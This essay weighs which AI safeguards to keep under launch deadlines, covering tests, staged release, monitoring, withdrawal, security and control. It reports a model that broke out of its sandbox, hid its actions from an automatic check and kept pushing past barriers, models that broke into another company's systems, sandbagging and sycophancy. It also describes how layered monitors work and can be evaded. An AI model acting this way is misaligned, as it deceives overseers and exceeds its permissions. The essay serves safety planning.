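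For a company facing a deadline, it matters most that the assessors are still available when the model is ready. Transluce's six weeks end in January 2027, and although OpenAI and Transluce intend a fuller assessment early that year, they have not settled the details. A model that OpenAI finishes after the six weeks end but before the fuller assessment begins could miss both.

Standing access also makes it harder for assessors to stay independent. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, and Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of the categories it can redact. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic also pays another of its assessors, the consulting firm Accenture, although it says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such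 assessors.

Testing also conflicts somewhat with security, because each additional person with deep access is someone a thief could bribe or impersonate. Most tests need only an interface to the model, which limits the danger. But Solaiman noted that reproducing a test may require the weights.

### Assuming the worst instead

The most serious objection to cutting tests last is that a company could assume a model is dangerous and protect it without testing. Much of the slow testing serves to establish that a model is dangerous enough to need protection, so under this approach the other safeguards would no longer depend on the tests. RAND applies the same reasoning when it recommends strong security by default for any potentially risky model that nobody has assessed.

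Anthropic did this when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had shown that each of its earlier models did not need ASL-3 protections. Opus 4 had enough knowledge of biological and chemical weapons that Anthropic could no longer show this, and settling the question would have taken more study. The company released the model with the protections in place and kept studying it. Assuming that the model needed them took little extra time because the filters and stronger security already existed. If it did not need them, Anthropic had used some computing power unnecessarily and blocked some harmless questions, which is far less serious than the risk of helping someone make a biological weapon.

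But Anthropic still relied on tests to decide how much to assume. The tests allowed it to rule out that Opus 4 needed the next level of protection, ASL-4, and that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, needed ASL-3. Without any tests, it could not have ruled out either and would have had to give every model the strongest protection it could imagine. Assuming the worst replaced only the last and slowest part of the testing, and Anthropic still needed the quicker part.

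OpenAI took the same approach to GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026, when it treated the model's hacking ability as possibly Critical before tests had confirmed it. This time the assumption delayed much of the company's work while engineers put protections in place. The April 2025 version of its framework had specified no safeguards for Critical models, and it committed the company to halting further development until OpenAI had specified some.

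The approach works best when the protections already exist and the company can accept using them on a model that may turn out not to need them, which is a reason to build them early. OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even if nobody has formally decided that it has. OpenAI also has a version of this approach for models that deliberately do badly in tests. If its testers cannot get such a model to show its real ability, they can use a cautious upper estimate of that ability.

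Assuming the worst about what a model can do also makes red-teaming more important, because safety then depends on whether the filters, monitors and security hold under attack. A team that is short of time and has its protections ready could therefore drop the slow capability studies, keep the quick ones and spend the time saved on attacking its own defences.

The approach fails when nobody knows which protection the model needs. A filter against biological weapons doesn't stop a model from deceiving its developers, and a company can't install a safeguard against a danger that no one has thought of. A broad set of tests gives the company some chance of finding such a danger, though tests can also miss one, as OpenAI's did with the long-running model that broke out of its sandbox.

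## The case for protecting staged release, monitoring and withdrawal to the last

A danger that tests miss first appears when people are already using the model. Staged release then limits the harm by keeping the number of users small, monitoring helps the developer notice the danger sooner, and the ability to withdraw the model lets the developer stop further use. If time is short, those who would cut these measures last would rather release a model to a hundred closely watched users after two weeks of tests than to everyone after four weeks.

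People who would protect these measures to the last argue that more testing of the same kind will not find a failure nobody thought to test for. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sheahan (2026) wrote that some failures inevitably arise only when a model meets the full range of real use, and suggested having a reasoning model look for them in users' responses. In *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026), OpenAI treats fixed tests as a way to measure known risks, and adds monitoring during training and use, as well as audits that deliberately stress the model.

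In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Karnofsky (2024) made a general case for learning by trying, though he applied it to companies' safety policies rather than their models. He thought it could easily take decades to understand AI's risks as well as the nuclear industry understands the risk of damage to a reactor core, which it can quantify. Some questions, such as how much a model would help someone make a chemical weapon, may have no solid answer until a model that clearly poses the risk exists. He therefore wanted companies to adopt rough policies early, find out what was wrong with them and revise them often, as they do with their products. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and through her has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

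His argument for releasing early to learn applies to models only if the first users can do little harm with the model and the company can withdraw it. A company can correct a bad policy a month after publishing it and has probably lost little, but by then a bad model may already have hurt someone.

### What limited use showed OpenAI

OpenAI met that condition with the long-running model that broke out of its sandbox, since only some staff were using it, under monitoring. According to OpenAI's account, published on 20 July 2026, the existing tests missed the problem because they did not match real use. Earlier models stopped when they met a barrier, while this one often kept trying for as long as it had time. In another case it disguised its actions to get past an automatic check, and wrote in its reasoning that this was the purpose. Because each step could look acceptable by itself, OpenAI's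 new monitor checks whole sequences of steps.

After pausing access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests. It found that when the model improved on these tests, it also behaved better in actual use. That isn't guaranteed, since a model might learn only to pass the tests. OpenAI also noticed that its models tended to lose track of instructions during long sessions, and trained this one to remember them.

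Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with its new monitor running. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be low severity. In the several weeks between the return of access and the July account, the company saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI gave no figures and replaying old failures doesn't test how well the monitor would catch new kinds.

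During the pause, OpenAI lost the use of a model that had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The pause also did not undo everything. As part of an open contest, the model had publicly posted results describing a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. Nobody was harmed, but dangerous information would have spread in the same way.

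Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for the pause and for its candour. But he argued in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026) that the company had mostly made the model easier to catch, without removing its willingness to break rules to finish a task. He doubted that the model had simply forgotten it was supposed to stay in its sandbox. He warned that a developer who patches each symptom and releases the model again will depend on monitors to hold back models that keep getting better at evading them, and may even teach a model to hide its intentions.

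This is a good objection to how OpenAI used what it learned, but a weaker one to limited, monitored use, without which OpenAI might not have known there was a cause to look for. Mowshowitz himself counts early warnings as the biggest advantage of improving models in small steps. The danger is that a company in a hurry will treat restoring access as the goal and stop investigating once the monitor works well enough.

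### How monitoring works and what it costs

OpenAI checks everything its model does with a method that uses little computing power and looks closely at only a small part, because having a second model read everything thoroughly might take as much computing power as the original work.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a monitoring system in which detectors read the model's internal activity on every token it generates. They pass anything suspicious to a series of automated investigators, each more sophisticated and using more computing power than the last. The investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that by the end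 of October the system had four automated layers before a person responded, and that OpenAI was testing it with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and red-teaming.

OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects something worrying. If a critical security boundary seems to have been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they cannot. This default is useful under deadline pressure because the people who want to continue have to show that it is safe.

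An invented example shows how much computing power layered monitoring can save. Suppose that a thorough review uses as much computing power as the session it examines. Reviewing every session would then add 100 per cent to the computing power used. If detectors add 2 per cent and pass on one session in 20 for review, the increase is only 7 per cent. But if the detectors catch 90 per cent of serious cases and the reviewers recognise 90 per cent of those they receive, the whole system catches only 81 per cent, and no one examines the cases that the detectors missed. A company that is short of chips can also make its detectors less sensitive, so that fewer sessions go to review, and still truthfully say that it monitors everything.

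OpenAI's actual overhead is about 20 per cent of the inference computing (the computing used to run models) that it monitors, and the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that the company will not pass the cost on to customers and did not disclose how much of its total computing it monitors. If the monitored work is a quarter of the total, monitoring adds 5 per cent to the company's computing. If all of the work is monitored, the company needs a fifth more chips for the same output.

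The coverage of monitoring matters as much as its design. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and for all tool use by Astra. It conceded that its earlier monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run that used tools. It widened the coverage after models under test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July.

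Monitoring can also be too slow. In the September 2026 incident, OpenAI's monitors raised an alert well within the target time, but the work still continued for more than two hours. An agent can copy private data in a few seconds, so a company also needs containment or filters against quick, irreversible actions.

Monitors may also become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI's investigators rely partly on the chain of thought, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked at two signs of whether that will keep working: how well a model can reason without writing its reasoning down, and how far it can control what it writes there. Better training on text and some design changes improve the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase the second. OpenAI calls both signs imperfect,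 but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chain of thought. A company that cuts its tests because it trusts its monitors should therefore recheck those monitors with each new model.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

A company can use the time between two release stages to strengthen defenses, as Anthropic did in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a model as good. It also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source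 security groups.

The partners found flaws much faster than anyone could repair them. *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (Anthropic, 22 May 2026) reported that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had reported 530 such flaws in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, and the maintainers had repaired 75 of them, or about 14 per cent. A repair took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

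The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had been repaired, disputed that Mythos was better at finding them than other models, and criticized Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic said that details would help attackers until the flaws were repaired, that it was still early in the usual 90-day repair period, and that it had probably missed some unannounced repairs. It also admitted that its reports were adding to the work of already overloaded maintainers. A delay between stages gives defenders time, but they also need enough staff to use it. A longer delay might have helped the maintainers more, though Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models soon.

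Anthropic also used the interval to build protections. In April it planned to test and improve new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Anthropic moved staff from other teams in the month before the launch and doubled the number of people working on the problem. On 22 May Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June.

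The short gap invites suspicion, especially since Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Nolan that the company released the model then because it had become more confident in its safeguards. Some evidence supports this. Outsiders who were offered a reward for breaking the filters spent more than 1,000 hours trying, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test.

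To save time, Anthropic openly accepted less precise filters. It set them to block far more than necessary and sent doubtful requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, which for a while also answered most questions about biology and chemistry. The filters acted in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but a biologist would have triggered them much more often. Anthropic also began to keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including that of business customers, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Much of the burden of the early date fell on users with harmless questions and customers who wanted privacy. For a team facing a deadline, over-broad filters are still a better way to save time than weaker ones, because the company can narrow them later.

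The delay was modest. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public nine weeks after the restricted release of Mythos Preview, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to offering a public version. Anthropic lost nine weeks of wider sales, but Fable 5 was a newer model, so the company had not simply held back a finished product.

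Anthropic had to withdraw the model three days after the launch. The US government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the filters, and it ordered Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and Willison (2026), a programmer whose script called the model every minute, lost access at 9:59 that evening. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can therefore withdraw it from the public within about five hours, even without warning.

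Anthropic argued that the order was disproportionate, because every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. It still built a new filter that stopped the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The public got Fable 5 back on 1 July, after customers had gone nearly three weeks without it over what Anthropic considered a minor weakness. Such disruption is a real drawback of withdrawal, and a reason to expect that companies will hesitate to use it when no government makes them.

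### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI voluntarily withdrew an updated version of GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also confirmed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The tests before release had mostly looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of people who have the old one. Users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but its release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the new version.

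The update began to reach users on Thursday 24 April, and everyone had it by Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users therefore had the full update for about two days before the first repair and about four before it was gone.

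This supports the case for withdrawal, because another week of the same tests would probably have given the same good scores. It also exposes a weakness in staged release. The A/B test was a small first stage, and its result was misleading because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. The update had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the training and the trial used much the same standard. A first stage needs a measure of harm that doesn't depend on whether users are pleased.

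The episode can also be used to argue for protecting tests. A test for flattery might have caught the problem, and expert testers did notice something before any harm was done. OpenAI accepted this and started adding tests for flattery to its release process. It promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to try out some releases with users who volunteer to give feedback, and said it would announce even small updates and their known faults.

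OpenAI could act within days because ordinary users easily notice flattery and because the company still had the old version. If a model gave slightly worse advice about rare illnesses, the problem might go unnoticed for months, and restoring the old version could not help anyone who had already followed the bad advice.

### When withdrawal comes too late

Everything so far assumes that the model runs on its developer's computers. A developer can't withdraw stolen weights, so relying on withdrawal also means relying on security. A company that plans to publish its weights could first offer the model through its own service for a few months and watch what happens. But publishing the weights is irreversible, and the company needs tests to justify it, including tests of what the model will do once someone has removed its refusal training.

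Even a hosted model may do irreversible harm on its first day. Suppose one user in a million would use it to cause a catastrophe and succeed. If the company picks 50 users at random, the chance that the group includes such a user is about one in 20,000. If it opens the model to a million people at once, the chance is about 63 per cent. A small first stage is therefore valuable even if nobody learns anything from it, and more so if the company checks who the 50 users are.

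The same numbers mean that a first stage without incidents is weak evidence that a model is safe. If the danger comes from one person in a million, fifty users will almost certainly not include such a person, and fifty respectable security teams are even less likely to include a criminal. The Glasswing partners could teach Anthropic a lot about what Mythos Preview was able to do, but not how well the filters for Fable 5 would withstand people trying to break them. Red-teaming has to supply that evidence, so a company that drops it and relies on stages alone will first face determined attackers at the final stage.

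A developer can also decide never to open the most dangerous abilities to everyone. Since October 2026, for example, Anthropic has offered security professionals three levels of access with fewer filters on hacking, and they must apply for the level that suits their work. This keeps the number of people who could cause a catastrophe small permanently, instead of for nine weeks, but the company must keep checking applicants.

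A company also learns nothing from a staged release if nobody is monitoring it, and little if the stages are too short. If it takes two weeks to discover a typical misuse and each stage lasts three days, the company will have opened the model to everyone before it sees what the first users did. Stages are easy to shorten under deadline pressure because the number of stages in the plan stays the same. A company can guard against this by deciding beforehand how long each stage must last and which findings would stop the next one.

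The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* also argues that tests before release miss dangers, citing the users who got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch. But because a dangerous model could also be stolen or escape before release, the think tank wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to build at all. This argument is hard to rebut for a model that could do catastrophic harm in a single use. However, far more failures, such as flattery, do limited harm and come to light in use, and refusing to build the models would mean giving up the chance to find and repair them.

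Unlike most other safeguards, staged release is still practical to adopt in the last week before launch, because offering a model to fewer people takes almost no preparation. Monitoring takes months to build. Withdrawal works smoothly only if the company has kept the previous version ready to run, has the chips to run it, and has authorized someone on duty to switch back, even outside working hours.

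## The case for ranking safeguards by cost

Because safeguards take such different amounts of time to put in place, some people would rank them by the resources they need instead of giving any kind of safeguard a fixed place in the order. They want the company to estimate how much risk each measure would remove and how much time, staff and computing power it would use, then keep the combination that removes the most risk with the resources left.

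The best argument for ranking safeguards by cost is that every kind of safeguard includes some measures that give far more protection for the effort than others. Deleting a forgotten copy of the weights may take an hour, while special hardware to keep out foreign intelligence agencies takes years. The first hundred runs of a test are also worth much more for the effort than the last hundred. A rule that tests are cut last protects all of these runs equally, even if the people doing the last hundred could have spent the day deleting that forgotten copy.

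### Hobbhahn's two layers

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn made an early attempt at such a choice for an imagined company that accepts at most three months' delay. He put the measures he considered absolutely necessary in a first layer and important but less urgent ones in a second. He compared the result to a car that has brakes but no seatbelts or airbags yet.

Hobbhahn started the first layer by asking developers to keep the chain of thought in words people can read, and not to switch to designs that reason in some other way. He thought readable reasoning was worth doubling the cost of ordinary use, and worth up to five times the cost where the stakes are high.

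If the chain of thought is readable and honest, Hobbhahn's first layer of defence relies mainly on closely monitoring what the model thinks and does. His second layer is control, a method developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Researchers using it assume that the model is scheming, or secretly working against its developers, and try to arrange its work so that it can't do serious harm. If the chain of thought is unreadable, control moves to the first layer and monitoring to the second. In both cases, the first layer also includes tests, research into when and why models scheme, and strong security, which should reach RAND's SL4 or higher by the time a model can replace a top researcher.

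Cost is part of the reason monitoring ranks so high. A simple probe needs only one small calculation on the model's internal activity, so a company could run thousands of them with almost no extra computing power. Staffing is fairly expensive, though, because people still have to collect examples of bad behaviour and adjust each probe until it raises few false alarms. Hobbhahn wanted every AI company to have a full team for this. A complete monitoring system also needs more than probes.

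Tests are in the first layer because without them a company cannot tell whether its monitoring and control measures work. Hobbhahn guessed that building these tests takes at least as much work as inventing the measures they check. Monitoring therefore takes considerably more work than building the monitor alone.

The second layer contains better versions of today's alignment training, basic research on interpretability and on supervising models that outperform their supervisors, more openness about safety plans, and a safety-first culture. Hobbhahn valued the basic research but thought it too risky to rely on with two or three years left. He doubted that any company could create the culture he wanted in that time. If he had to choose one part of that culture, he would have a company's leaders agree on what evidence would make them pause, and then look for that evidence.

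Hobbhahn's reasoning also shows that a measure's value can depend on how the model is used. Training a model to resist jailbreaks could be essential for a public chatbot, but a company that gives the model only to trusted staff does not need this training, which might even make the model harder to correct. Neither layer includes staged public release, which fits Hobbhahn's concern about a model that sabotages its developer from inside.

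Hobbhahn called the plan a minimum and pointed out an inconsistency in it: a company that refuses to pause for more than three months may also refuse to pay extra for readable reasoning. He wanted someone to assume a particular safety budget and level of risk and estimate how much each measure would help. He thought even rough guesses would be informative.

### Preparing for later models

*Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, also from January 2025, ranks measures more explicitly. It is a plan for an imaginary responsible developer called Magma, which cares only about catastrophes on the scale of AI systems or a small group of people seizing power. The author scores measures by how much safety they provide for their cost, how useful they are to other developers, and how much an early start helps.

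Raising awareness of the risks, preparing to use AI for safety research, and preparing extreme security scored highest. Defences for the outside world, such as technology against new weapons, gained less from an early start, because the author expected them to need AI as strong as the attacker's, and expected that such AI could do most of the work itself.

The author also recommended that Magma spend most of its safety resources on preparing for later models until AI at least triples the speed of AI software research. The author thought extreme risk from the current model was probably low before then. For a company in the last week before a launch, this advice favours cutting tests of the finished model over cutting the security project that won't be ready for two years.

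That conclusion depends on what counts as harm. A flattering chatbot or a criminal who uses a model to hack a hospital hardly matters in Magma's calculation, but would matter a great deal to most regulators and customers. The assumption about current models is also outdated. By August 2026 OpenAI was treating Astra's hacking ability as possibly critical, so frontier developers can no longer assume that the serious danger will come only from later models.

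The early-start score is still useful because it corrects a fault in ranking measures one launch at a time. Suppose a monitor takes 12 staff-weeks to build and can serve six models. A team with six weeks left would never build it if they counted all that work against the first launch, but the work averages two staff-weeks per launch across all six. A company that considers only the present deadline will keep making small repairs and may reach its tenth launch without the monitor.

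### Ten people on the inside

Hobbhahn and the Magma plan both assume that the people in charge want to reduce the risk. In *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research considered a company where they mostly do not. He distinguished four levels of caution. The most careful developer makes a full safety case, which Shlegeris takes to mean less than a 1 per cent chance that its AIs escape in their first year of use, and less than 5 per cent even if a model tries hard to defeat the safeguards. A reasonable developer in a rush would like to be careful but has too little time. An unreasonable developer in a rush is bad at safety and unwilling to put much effort into it. The fourth developer is in a war for survival, considers defeat as bad as an AI takeover, and will accept far greater risks.

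Shlegeris then imagined ten employees of the unreasonable developer who are very concerned about misaligned AI. The company lets its staff start projects without much permission, but the ten have little influence. They can do something only if tolerating it is less trouble for the company than firing them.

The safeguards used by the ten safety staff inside the company must therefore need little computing power. They must also be easy for everyone else to comply with, because the company will reverse any measure that makes a colleague's work harder. Shlegeris concluded that researchers should develop control techniques whose complicated parts one team can handle alone. People outside the company could help by doing research that the ten can use straight away.

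Shlegeris sometimes imagined the ten having 3 per cent of the company's computing power, and commenters disputed the figure. One commenter, who had persuaded him to raise it, said that ten people among about a thousand researchers would normally get 1 per cent, but might get more because some of their projects, such as monitoring internal use, would be easy to justify on other grounds. Rohin Shah, the lead author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, started from the same 1 per cent but lowered it to 0.3, because the ten don't need much computing power and the company presumably values their work less than other research.

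Another commenter thought 3 per cent was probably more than OpenAI had promised its former superalignment team. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes that promise as 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by 2023, over four years. If a company's computing power has since grown tenfold, a fifth of the old total is only 2 per cent of the new one. Gan's economic model starts from a 5 per cent share for safety research, and the paper cites a call by Bengio and others to spend at least a third of research budgets on safety and ethical use.

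These shares determine which safeguards the ten can run. If their monitoring needed an extra 20 per cent of the computing power used by the work it covered, as OpenAI's does, a team with 3 per cent of the company's total could monitor work that uses 15 per cent of it. A team with 0.3 per cent could monitor work that uses only 1.5 per cent, so it would have to rely on simple probes or watch only the most dangerous uses.

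Shah did not think the computing power mattered much, since a team can do useful safety work with 0.3 per cent. His main objection was that "approximately zero useful things" leave everyone else's work unchanged. He thought Shlegeris had greatly underestimated how complicated a large company's systems are. Even finding out how a system works means interrupting the people who run it. Another commenter agreed, adding that engineers leave a system alone once it just about works, so any change has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it. Someone suggested in reply that Shah was generalizing too much from Google, whose systems are unusually complicated.

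Shah conceded one exception. The ten could monitor the internal use of models asynchronously, reading records afterwards without holding up the work. This would be a small burden, and the ten could make it more welcome by including analyses the company wants for its own purposes. But this form of monitoring, which uses up the least goodwill, also prevents the least, because it can't stop anything while it is happening.

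### Greenblatt's plans and a later proposal

Ryan Greenblatt, who developed many of these ideas with Shlegeris, covers the whole range of political support in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025). Plan A assumes strong international cooperation, which would allow about ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment, then hands further work over to AIs in a rather makeshift way. Plan D is close to Shlegeris's scenario, with a small team and limited computing power. Under Plan E, almost nobody makes an effort, so the priority is to win more support.

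Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover range from 7 per cent under Plan A to 75 per cent under Plan E. These figures are one person's judgement, but if they are roughly right, how much time and support a company has matters more than how well it divides them. Greenblatt nevertheless thought most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, which puts much of the responsibility on the leaders and staff of AI companies.

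The most detailed proposal since then, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is for the other end of the range. It recommends a version of Plan A in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Greenblatt is one of its six authors, according to the forum discussion *AI 2040 Plan A thread*. Another, Daniel Kokotajlo, called a verified agreement between the two countries the least bad plan he knew of, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

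Such an agreement does not help a team whose launch is six weeks away. But one of the authors explained in a discussion of *AI 2040* that the group wrote its supplement on alignment for Plan C, where a company has much less time. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project has also proposed minimum shares of computing power for customers and for transparent safety research. With a guaranteed share, Shlegeris's ten employees would not have to be inconspicuous to get chips.

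### A worked example

The exercise that Hobbhahn asked for needs only a little arithmetic. Let R₀ be the risk without any safeguards, and let e be the share of the risk that a safeguard removes. If the safeguards are independent, each removes its share of whatever the others have left, and the remaining risk is

R = R₀ × (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

Two safeguards that each remove half of the risk therefore leave a quarter of it.

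Suppose a company has six staff-weeks left before a launch and can choose from five measures. All the numbers are invented.

| Measure | Staff-weeks | Share of risk removed (e) |
|---|---|---|
| Security fixes | 3 | 0.5 |
| Tests | 2 | 0.3 |
| Monitoring | 2 | 0.4 |
| Staged release | 1 | 0.3 |
| Interpretability audit | 3 | 0.15 |

The best choice is security, monitoring and staged release. Together they take exactly six weeks and leave 21 per cent of the original risk (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7). If the company replaces monitoring with tests, it uses the same six weeks but leaves 24.5 per cent.

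Suppose that monitoring works well only if tests have shown what to look for, and that without them it removes 0.1 of the risk instead of 0.4. Security, monitoring and staged release then leave 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 31.5 per cent of the risk. Security, tests and staged release still leave 24.5 per cent, so they become the best choice. Tests removed less risk than monitoring when the company considered each measure separately, but dependence between safeguards can reverse a ranking. A small dependence would be enough in this case, because tests become the better choice once monitoring without them removes less than 0.3 of the risk.

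The best set also changes with the time available:

| Staff-weeks | Best set if all are independent | Risk left | Best set if monitoring needs tests | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Security, tests, monitoring, staged release | 14.7% | Same | 14.7% |
| 6 | Security, monitoring, staged release | 21% | Security, tests, staged release | 24.5% |
| 5 | Tests, monitoring, staged release | 29.4% | Same | 29.4% |
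| 4 | Security, staged release | 35% | Same | 35% |
| 3 | Monitoring, staged release | 42% | Tests, staged release | 49% |

Security is in the best set of measures at six weeks, out at five and back in at four. Security takes three weeks, so a five-week budget would leave room for only one of the two-week measures, or for staged release and an idle week. At four weeks, security and staged release fit exactly. A company that always picks the best set for the time available therefore can't drop measures in a fixed order as time runs out. It has to choose again whenever the budget changes, which adds work when it is already short of time.

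### Guesses about the shares

The weeks in such a calculation come from people who have done similar work, but the shares are mostly guesses. A company can replay recorded incidents and count how many its monitor catches, but it can't count the thefts its security prevented, and it has no record of past catastrophes to show how often a test would have averted one. Uuk and colleagues asked experts whether they agreed that a measure would be effective, but the answers don't provide a number for e.

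The arithmetic is better at ruling out safeguards that remove little risk for the time they take than at choosing between two good ones. In the worked example with independent safeguards, the interpretability audit would have to remove more than half of the risk, over three times the assumed share, to belong in the six-week set. A company could therefore badly underestimate the audit and still be right to drop it. But nobody could estimate the shares for tests and monitoring accurately enough to tell 0.3 from 0.4.

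A single percentage for each measure also hides which dangers it covers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) avoids this by multiplying the measures' chances of a miss separately for each class of request. In its example, access controls have a 98 per cent chance of catching an attempt to retrieve data without permission, and no chance of catching anything else.

This can change the answer completely. Suppose half of the risk in the worked example comes from theft, which the security fixes stop entirely, and half from misuse by customers, which they do not affect. Security still removes 50 per cent of the total risk. If monitoring helps only against misuse, the 40 per cent of the total that it removes is 80 per cent of the misuse risk. Using the five weeks for security and monitoring then leaves 10 per cent of the original risk. The table's five-week set omits security,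 so it leaves all of the theft risk, which is 50 per cent of the original total. A company should therefore check that it has some protection against each serious danger before it ranks safeguards by cost.

The people who supply the guesses may also want to launch on time. If the monitor is ready and the tests are not, they may be tempted to decide that monitoring removes 0.5. A company can reduce this temptation by writing the shares down months earlier and asking someone with no stake in the launch date to review them. Defenders of the arithmetic can fairly add that people who always cut security or tests last are guessing too, and that a guess in a spreadsheet is easier to dispute than one implicit in a rule.

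### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying the failure rates of safeguards can greatly understate the risk that they all fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the safeguards always fail in the same circumstances, all ten fail 10 per cent of the time, so the company would be just as safe with one.

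Real safeguards are only partly independent. *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for layered protections around AI models, calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact", because layers often share training data, underlying models or infrastructure. It proves that adding layers cannot guarantee a risk below the chance of a shared cause of failure. Suppose that a shared fault disables every monitor 5 per cent of the time, and that each monitor otherwise misses 10 per cent of attacks independently. About 6 per cent of attacks then get past both of two monitors, instead of the 1 per cent given by multiplying their 10 per cent miss rates. A third monitor lowers this to 5.1 per cent, but adding more cannot bring it below 5 per cent.

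Such faults can be ordinary. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that if a company uses one model to judge another from the same family, an input that fools the first may fool the second. A filter on requests and a filter on answers may both fail on Telugu, an Indian language, written in Latin letters. Miss rates measured in English would then be a poor guide to how often the filters fail in an Indian user's conversation.

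Dung and Mai's work is also the best evidence that the techniques that are easiest to adopt tend to fail together. They reasoned about whether each of seven alignment techniques would fail under seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in ability or a model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour. The three techniques that are easiest to add to present training methods were training on people's ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker model to train a stronger one. These three shared almost all of their weaknesses, largely because they rely on the same training process. The techniques that would reduce performance most or require the most labour did not have the same weaknesses. A company that adopted the easiest techniques first could therefore have several in place but get roughly the protection of one.

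Dung and Mai describe this analysis as exploratory. They reached their ratings by argument instead of experiment, and they left out tests and monitoring, which are among the things a company is most likely to cut before a launch. Their results are a warning about cheap safeguards in general, but they don't show that any particular pair of monitors will fail together.

Dung and Mai also found a more promising combination at moderate cost. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, which might expose a model that is faking. Representation engineering finds and adjusts patterns in a model's internal activity, and it works in several conditions where debate fails. Together they avoided almost all the weaknesses on the list, although nobody had yet shown that debate works in a leading model. Dung and Mai concluded that a technique that fails more often can be worth more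 than a reliable one if it fails under different conditions from the other techniques in use.

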